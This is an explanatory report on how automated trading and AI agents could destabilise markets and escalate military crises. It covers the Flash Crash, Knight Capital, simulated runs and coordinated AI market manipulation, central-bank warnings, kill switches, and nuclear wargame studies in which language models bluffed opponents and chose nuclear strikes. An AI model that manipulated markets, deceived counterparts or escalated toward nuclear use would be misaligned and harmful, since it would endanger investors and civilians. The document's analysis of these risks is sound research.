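On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. That September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American securities and futures markets, published a joint reconstruction of the crash.

Worries about European government debt had been pushing prices down all day, and fewer investors than usual were offering to buy. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini's value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling the contracts protected the mutual fund company against a further fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

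Tying sales to volume is reasonable when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, as it usually does but did not on 6 May. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling, largely to one another, to reduce their holdings. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund company's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken the company more than five hours.

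The E-mini fell 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, and then another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Offers to buy it fell to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Trading in individual shares then became disorderly. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after an unusually large price movement so that staff could check the data and the firm's exposure. Once these systems paused, some sell orders could be filled only at placeholder bids of a cent or less. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

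Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers the market needed. In the example of Ann's fund, this is like losing the eight funds that buy when prices fall, while each sale also moves prices further than before.

Manipulation may have played a part too. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel. American authorities said his sell orders added to the pressure on the E-mini that day. But he had switched off his spoofing program before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders can't explain why the fall became self-reinforcing.

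The trading programs of 2010 were simple, and none was superhuman in the sense that AlphaZero is. The Flash Crash therefore shows how quickly automated selling can trigger more selling, but not whether more capable systems would make a crash more or less likely. A more capable program might have stopped selling when it detected that buyers had left, but many such programs might have reacted at the same moment and made the crash worse.

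### Knight Capital's faulty software

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of faulty software. The SEC described the cause in an order the following year. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2012 the firm wrote a new program that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. A technician installed the new program on seven servers but missed the eighth.

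When the market opened, the eighth server responded to the signal by running Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, so the program kept buying and selling. Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new program from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

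Knight's loss did not require other firms to behave in any particular way. A second technician checking the installation could have prevented it, and an automatic limit on the firm's total holdings would have kept it small. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but nothing in the system enforced it.

A *kill switch*, which immediately stops a system from trading, would also have helped. But in the Flash Crash, many firms stopped their systems, which made prices fall further.

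### Simulated investors who withdraw together

In May 2026, the European Central Bank published a simulation in which AI systems decided whether to withdraw their money from an investment. Systems trained by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in many of the collusion experiments, withdrew together even when the investment was fundamentally sound. Investors run by language models behaved in more varied ways.

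Investors can end up fleeing a sound fund. Suppose ten people each put $10 into a fund that buys bonds. The bonds will return 5% by the end of the year, so if everyone waits, each can expect $10.50. Anyone who leaves early gets $10, but the fund has to sell bonds at 80 cents on the dollar to raise the cash, and the people who stay bear that loss.

| Number who leave early | Each of them receives | Each person who stays receives |
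|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.21 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $9.84 |
| 5 | $10.00 | $7.88 |

Each person does better by staying if at most one other person leaves, and by leaving otherwise. Everyone staying is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone leaving. If they all leave, the fund can raise only $80 and each person gets $8, even though nothing was wrong with the bonds.

The way Q-learning works may explain why it tends towards the worse equilibrium. Early in training, each program chooses more or less at random, so about half of them leave and staying earns about $7.88. The programs learn that leaving is better and seldom try staying again. By the time their choices are no longer random, they all leave, which keeps leaving the better choice for each of them.

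The variety among language models is mildly reassuring, since a run needs many investors to move at once. But a simulation doesn't show how varied they would be in a real market, where firms may buy the same model and give it similar instructions and news. Variety also makes the outcome harder to predict. In the example, two nervous investors out of ten are enough to make it sensible for the rest to leave.

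### Speculators who plan ahead

Trading programs can also profit from the predictable reactions of others. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, two of the economists behind the experiments on collusion between trading programs. Their research shows how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate *positive-feedback investors*, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

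To see why this might pay, suppose a share is worth $100 and every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves its price by $1. The speculators know its true value. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the research.)

| Step | Price | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 3,000 shares | $100 to $103 | $101.50 |
| Trend followers see the rise and buy 5,000 | $103 to $108 | $105.50 |
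| Speculators sell their 3,000 | $108 to $105 | $106.50 |
| Trend followers see the fall and sell their 5,000 | $105 to $100 | $102.50 |

The speculators make $5 a share, or $15,000 in total, and the trend followers lose the same amount. The price rises by 8% and falls back without any news about the company.

The scheme works only if speculators wait to sell. If one sold at $103, before the trend followers had bought, the price would drop and the trend would never start. A program has a reason to wait, or even to buy a share that it correctly values at no more than its price, only if it plans several steps ahead. With several speculators, each also has to rely on the others not to sell first, which is the same problem as in tacit collusion.

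Economists have traditionally argued that skilled speculators make markets more stable, because they buy when prices are low and sell when they are high. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann pointed out in 1990 that skilled speculators can make markets less stable when other investors follow trends. Dou and Goldstein's research suggests that AI could make this problem worse. Whether it does depends on how many investors follow trends and how quickly they learn to stop, which they would have good reason to do if they kept losing money this way.

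### What central bankers expect

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall considered how AI might threaten financial stability. He was then an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for such threats. FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* reports his concern that trading systems built on neural networks might make the market brittle by acting alike, or might pursue goals that conflicted with the public good. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Les Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

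In a November 2026 speech, Hall warned that AI agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten *liquidity provision*, the service of standing ready to buy and sell, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). But Hall did not call for new regulations. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises his view that people have always delegated decisions to agents whose interests differed from their own, and that firms need good governance and clear accountability when they do.

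Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, sounded more open to new rules. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that AI agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from what their owners intended. She argued that regulators should ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, not only whether each firm uses its models well. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interpreted the speech as a possible change of course for the Bank, which had for years considered existing rules sufficient. Breeden herself said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

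US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr shares these worries. In November 2026 he gave what he called his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. Traders might come to rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The broadcaster CNA reports that Barr is concerned that this could lead to herd-like trading and that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets.

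CNA also reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a significant risk. This is weak evidence about trading systems, because the respondents' concerns included cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

Barr and the Bank of England both worry about bank deposits as well as trading. A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can fail if too many of them withdraw at once. An AI agent that watches the news and moves its user's savings to the safest or best-paying account could serve that user well, but millions of these agents could drain a bank's deposits before its managers had time to meet. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion in a single day in March 2023.

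Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee discussed both dangers in November. The committee accepted that the harm could arise even if every system pursued its intended objectives. It also judged that important parts of the financial system still make only limited use of AI agents, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. The Bank of England's summary adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions among groups of them. In July, the FCA's *The Mills Review* had similarly argued that, in consumer finance, the risk shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the system as AI moves from recommending to acting.

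None of these officials has reported a crash caused by AI agents. They base their warnings on how such a crash could happen and on experience with simpler programs, so the warnings are better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is.

### How much autonomy financial firms give their agents

The most detailed evidence on current use comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full survey, and most of the detailed results come from those 105.

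| Type of agent in use | Share of full respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent, mostly supporting human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that can act within set limits | 46% | 48 |
| Agents with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The categories overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent. Business Quarter applies the 80% figure only to agents that support human decisions, while Legal 500 applies it to agents of any kind.

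Few firms are letting these agents trade. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Language-model agents reacting alike are therefore unlikely to crash the British market at present.

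But the 2% figure is less reassuring than it seems. The survey counts firms, and one firm that handles a large share of trading could matter more than fifty small ones. The ten most active respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important. The survey also covers only the firms that took part. Older trading algorithms, like those involved in the Flash Crash, can sell automatically without meeting the survey's definition of an AI agent.

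Agents can also make people act alike without trading themselves. If 50 fund managers ask the same model what to do after prices fall and it advises them all to sell, they may sell together even though a person approves every order. In the survey, the three largest companies providing access to AI models accounted for 54% of firms' reported relationships with such providers. AI advice may therefore vary much less than one would expect from the number of firms, although two customers of the same company may use different models or instructions and so make different decisions.

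Firms' own checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had built, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. Continuous monitoring was less common than checks before use. Even a firm that monitored its agent perfectly would see only its own orders, and would not learn that others had made the same choice until the price had fallen.

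### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A *circuit breaker* halts trading automatically when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Individual shares also have limits. For most large companies, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced the limits on individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds, which had been too high to stop the crash.

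A trading halt helps if something changes while it lasts. In the example of Ann's fund, suppose *g* is 0.9, so a 1% shock would eventually cause a fall of 10%. The first five rounds of selling lower prices by 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 points, or 4.1 points in total. Suppose a halt then gives buyers time to see that shares are cheap, and their return lowers *g* to 0.5. The remaining rounds add only about 0.66 points, and the fall ends near 4.8%. If *g* is still 0.9 when trading resumes, the halt only delays the 10% fall.

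The five-second pause of 2010 appears to have worked in this way, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, American share trading halted on four days. Prices kept falling for part of that month because investors were reacting to bad news that was real, and a halt could not change it.

Halts can also make a fall worse. An investor who has to sell today and sees the market down 6% will hurry to sell before a halt at 7%. If many investors do this, they trigger the halt. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities then suspended it. AI agents might speed up this rush to sell, since each can know the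 threshold and calculate how close the market is to it.

Halting trade in some assets can cause problems in others. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 automatic pauses interrupted trading in individual American shares and funds. Some of those funds hold a basket of shares, and traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its basket. With many of the shares halted, traders could no longer tell what the baskets were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Halts can also spread a fall in prices, because an investor who can't sell one asset may sell another that is still trading.

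A kill switch stops a particular system or firm instead of the whole market. It suits a case like Knight Capital's, where one firm's orders were plainly wrong. But switching off a system does not remove the positions it has already taken. A firm that had bought shares and was about to sell futures to offset the risk would be left with unhedged shares, and its staff would have to deal with them by hand in a falling market.

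Breeden suggested exploring broader guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Their effect would depend on what the AI systems were doing at the time. Suppose 18 funds are selling as prices fall and eight are buying, so *g* is 0.5 and a 1% shock causes a fall of 2%. AI runs all eight buyers and four of the sellers. Switching off every AI system would leave 14 sellers and no buyers, which would raise *g* to 0.7 and increase the fall to 3.3%. If AI ran all eight buyers and 12 of the sellers, switching it off would lower *g* to 0.3 and limit the fall to about 1.4%.

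Regulators would therefore need to know within seconds which orders come from AI systems and whether those systems are buying or selling. They would also have to decide what counts as faulty, because a switch that responds only to malfunctioning models would not stop agents that all work as designed and sell at the same time.

In Project Logos, the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets in which AI agents act as portfolio managers. The researchers hope to learn which features of the agents' design lead to herding. Breeden said that such simulations could also test market-wide guardrails, and whether agents could take public goals such as stability into account when they trade. A useful test of a trading halt would have to include agents that know the rule in advance, because real traders would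 know it.

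## Escalation in military contests

Many trading errors can be reversed, as when exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, but nobody can undo an air strike. The most serious mistakes in war are those that enlarge it. *Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing an important line, such as the first attack on a city or the entry of another country.

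### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A side knowingly crosses a line | In February 1917, Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, accepting that the United States might enter the war |
| Inadvertent | A side acts on purpose but misjudges how its opponent will see the action | In October 1950, American forces advanced into North Korea despite Chinese warnings, and China joined the war |
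| Accidental | A side does something it never meant to do | In August 1940, German bombers that had lost their way hit London; Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany soon began bombing London on purpose |

An AI system could contribute to deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. A planning system might recommend a strike because it predicts an advantage, wrongly predict how the enemy will interpret a troop movement, or misidentify an airliner as a bomber. More reliable software reduces accidents, but it doesn't prevent inadvertent escalation, in which a move goes as planned but alarms the enemy more than anyone foresaw.

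### Why a state can win more often and end up worse off

Suppose two states dispute an island worth 10 units to each of them. If they fight a war over it, each has an even chance of winning and will lose 4 units in the fighting. Each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 4, or 1 unit, from war, compared with 5 units from dividing the island equally and peacefully. War lowers their combined expected total from 10 units to 2, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

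The example now also includes a small chance that the fighting grows into a wider war, in which each side would lose 500 units. One state buys an AI planning system that wins more often but makes the wider war more likely, because it strikes faster and further.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the island | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of a wider war | 1% | 3% |
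| Expected gain from the island | 5 | 8 |
| Cost of fighting | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost of a wider war | 5 | 15 |
| Overall result | −4 | −11 |

The system is worth 3 extra units on the island, which would justify raising the risk of a wider war by only 0.6 percentage points. An army could confirm that the system wins more often long before it could tell whether the added risk stays within that limit. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 40 simulated wars with the system and 40 without it to confirm the improvement in its chance of winning. To detect a rise in the risk of a wider war from 1% to 1.6%, it would need more than 5,000 of each, and the simulations would have to represent the enemy's reactions correctly.

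### Payne's nuclear crisis simulations

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they can escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. One state had the larger army, and the other had more nuclear warheads (1,944 compared with 347) and more accurate missiles.

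On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not their numerical ranks. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a *signal*, the action it claimed it would take, and privately chose its real *action*. The opponent could see both on later turns, so each side could learn how far to trust the other. Accidents sometimes escalated a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the side responsible was told that this was an accident.

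The side that escalated further on a turn usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side with a large enough lead won the game.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
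| Games with a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |

*Tactical* nuclear weapons are for military targets on or near the battlefield, while *strategic* ones threaten the enemy's homeland and cities. Payne reports tactical use by at least one side in 95% of games, or 20 of the 21. This may be slightly too high because the count includes every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95% figure for threats alone, but in the paper, 95% of games had nuclear signals from both sides and 95% had tactical use.

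All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that described the enemy as preparing a massive strike and whoever struck first as likely to survive. The other two times, accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2, one of which was a final warning.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games, and its most escalatory action in a typical game was to move them forward. With a deadline, it used them in every game. If its game against itself is counted once, it used them in one of five games without a deadline and all eight with one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the models were told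 that their state or government might be destroyed. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario.

The models also misled each other. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the level of a nuclear test and above, it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on turn 19, just after Gemini had predicted a purely conventional attack. Payne describes the attempts at deception as spontaneous, but each model had to give a public signal and choose a private action, and the rules allowed the two to differ. The attempts were therefore closer to permitted bluffs than to the invented quotes in the vending-machine tests.

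Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to yield, or that models treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation.

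A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized backing down. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and the scenarios included warnings that the state would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down. This is like scoring the planning system in the island example only on whether it wins the island. The results are good evidence that models will cross the nuclear threshold when doing so improves their score, but much weaker evidence that they prefer to cross it.

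Nuclear-level actions also usually failed to make opponents back down, with the other side de-escalating on its next move only 25% of the time. When Claude played itself, each copy treated the other's threats as credible, and they used nuclear weapons on turn four and the game ended on turn seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A conflict between two sides running the same model may therefore be very dangerous or very stable, depending on the model.

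### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives a less alarming picture of nuclear use. It tested eight language models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times.

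Half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and each offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use of nuclear force together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

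These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because they measure single answers while Payne's measure whole crises. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If models chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, independently each time, 47% of such games would include it. Real decisions aren't independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but a rate that looks negligible in a questionnaire can still mean a high risk of nuclear use over a long crisis.

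The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts. A commander who asked it for advice once could not know whether asking again would produce the opposite recommendation.

The share of nuclear threats and use depended more on which country the model was advising than on added pressure. It averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because governments do have different nuclear doctrines. In a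 sample of the written explanations, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Claude's answers on escalation in a crisis were among the least forceful, but it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the seven other models. A model's score for avoiding escalation would therefore be a poor guide to its advice on a treaty. On whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it in nearly every answer.

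### Earlier studies and the human baseline

Researchers had raised similar concerns about older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues then compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that models can be. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because the comparison had no nuclear options and used models that are now several generations old.

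Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same tasks as the models. Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people may also be readier to use nuclear weapons in a game than in reality. Experienced officials would need to play Payne's game under the same scoring rule before anyone could say how much of the escalation comes from the models rather than from the game.

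Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis. However, Jacquelyn Schneider concluded from human wargames that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to a pre-emptive attack, as quoted in Alnajar's review of a book on AI and geopolitics. A system without emotions would not get angry, but it could still be overconfident or make its users overconfident.

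### How much the wording matters

Both of these studies and a third tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results across them can show how much they depend on the test.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on one final move against an enemy that could not retaliate. Each model was told that its leaders expected to win, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory in every scenario.

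| Test of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use in all games |
| Jensen and colleagues, choice of five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, enemy unable to retaliate | Nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of answers |

These results measure different things, so they can't contradict one another. But someone who read only one of the studies could conclude that GPT-5.2 almost never recommends nuclear use, or that it almost always does, depending on which one they read.

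The language a model reasons in can change whether it recommends a launch. When the state was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to write out its analysis in English contained no advice about strategy, but it more than doubled the original 40% rate.

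In the ordinary English runs of that scenario, Claude launched in 8% of the runs where its reasoning included moral terms and in 65% of those where it did not. This doesn't prove that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced both together. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Players' goals also seem to affect escalation. In a simulated border dispute described in the online magazine War on the Rocks, two nuclear-armed states avoided war in the first two runs, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players in those runs set their own agendas, while Touchent's players had instructions to win.

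This sensitivity weakens any claim about what a given model would do in a real war, but it is not a good reason to trust the models. A real crisis involves deadlines, threats to national survival and the need to win, so officers will mention them in their prompts. If such details can make a cautious model aggressive, tests with neutral wording will not show how it would behave in a crisis.

### Whether results from chatbots apply to military systems

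Researchers use wargames to study human judgement. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming specialist, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide data about the models but little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. They also suggest a reason for the models' behaviour. The classic texts of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on this material would learn much more about making threats than about accepting a limited defeat.

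Their objection is right about using the simulations to forecast wars between people. It has less force against using them to judge how safe the models are, because that requires data about the models. Developers could also test the explanation based on training texts by adding material on ending wars and seeing whether the models' choices change.

Another doubt about these experiments is that nobody intends to put the models in command. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but adds that such systems already advise human strategists. An adviser can influence a war by choosing which options the commander sees and how to describe them. Its influence depends on the people who read the advice, and none of these experiments included such people. Jensen and colleagues add that a military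 product with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the general model it is built on, so each product needs its own tests.

AI may also help leaders avoid escalation. Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that simulations could show them where crises tend to get out of control. Such simulations would be useful to the extent that their results stay the same when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter, but current models' results often change.

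### The flash war argument

Language models give advice that people have time to consider. Weapons that choose their own targets may not leave that time. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of a *flash war*, a clash between automated systems that escalates before people can stop it. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Opposing forces use systems that can attack without waiting for a person.
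2. Those systems react to each other in ways that neither side predicted.
3. The exchange moves faster than people can follow.
4. Nobody has the authority to halt both sides.
5. The damage is real and lasting.

Weapons that can fire on their own already exist, mainly for defence. Ships and bases use them against incoming missiles, which may leave a crew only seconds to respond. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft after misidentifying them. Both aircraft were friendly, so the errors did not start another war, but the same mistake against a neutral country's aircraft might have.

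Two such systems can also produce a result that neither owner wanted. In 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon set their prices for a biology textbook based on each other's prices. One charged slightly less than its rival, and the other charged about 27% more than the first. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price to more than $23 million. Armies are even less able to foresee such a loop, because each keeps its software secret and can test it only against a guess at the enemy's software.

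The speed of an exchange determines how long people have to notice that it is escalating. If each round is 27% more violent than the last, the violence grows elevenfold in ten rounds, which takes ten days at one round a day and ten minutes at one round a minute. But an exchange at any speed dies down if each response is smaller than the last, as does selling in a falling market. The rules for responding are therefore as important as the speed, and a commander can set them in advance.

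Physical weapons limit this speed. Ships and aircraft take hours to reach a new area, and launchers run out of missiles. An exchange between automated forces could destroy everything within range in minutes, but the fighting would take longer to spread to another region and would usually require new orders to do so. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because software can spread without any ships or aircraft having to move.

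The best-supported premise is that military contests have no referee. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but neither army controls the other's systems, and one that switched off its own might leave itself open to attack. Two governments could agree in advance on a hotline or rules for disengaging, but they would have to trust each other to follow those rules during a fight.

But lasting damage does not always lead to war. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Leaders may find it easier to hold back when they lose machines than when they lose crews.

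The argument that a local clash could escalate out of control within minutes is convincing. A full war would still depend on political leaders, who would have to decide what the clash meant. They may have little reliable information, since neither side might know why its own systems fired. Nobody can say how likely a flash war is, because none has happened and the evidence comes from accidents and markets.

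### When AI also makes the strategy

In *AI as Strategist*, Michael Mazarr (2026), a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, imagines leaders handing over the larger decisions too. Governments would follow the advice of AI models that were mostly responding to other governments' models, trading dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage. Leaders might then be afraid to intervene, because taking back control would mean slowing down while the other side did not.

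Unlike a flash war, this does not require any weapon to fire automatically. People could approve every order and still lose control of the overall direction, because each order would make sense only as part of a sequence that no person had planned. Mazarr accepts that leaders may never hand over strategy completely. He is more concerned about gradual dependence, and cites evidence that people faced with tiring and uncertain problems tend to rely on a model instead of reasoning for themselves.

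A model's ability to explain the danger of escalation is weak evidence that it will avoid it. Mazarr tried several scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and found that even models that recognised the risk could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves, though he describes this evidence as anecdotal. In Payne's records, Claude, playing against itself, wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, and on the same turn it chose an expanded nuclear campaign. It argued that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

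### Military uses in 2026

Armed forces use AI mainly to find targets, guide weapons and prepare plans. In February 2024, an American official told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That April, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined targets independently. In Ukraine, some drones can lock on to a target and steer themselves over the final stretch if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

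Militaries have started using language models more recently. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but did not establish what the model had done. Some researchers want to replace much of a military headquarters with AI agents. Such proposals assume, according to Military Strategy Magazine, that language models are suitable for planning whole campaigns and that they can handle the parts of war that depend on judgement as well as those that depend on calculation. Repeated runs gave different results in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption, at least for nuclear crises.

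### Rules on human control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

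Most of the directive concerns what happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt from the reviews if an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets.

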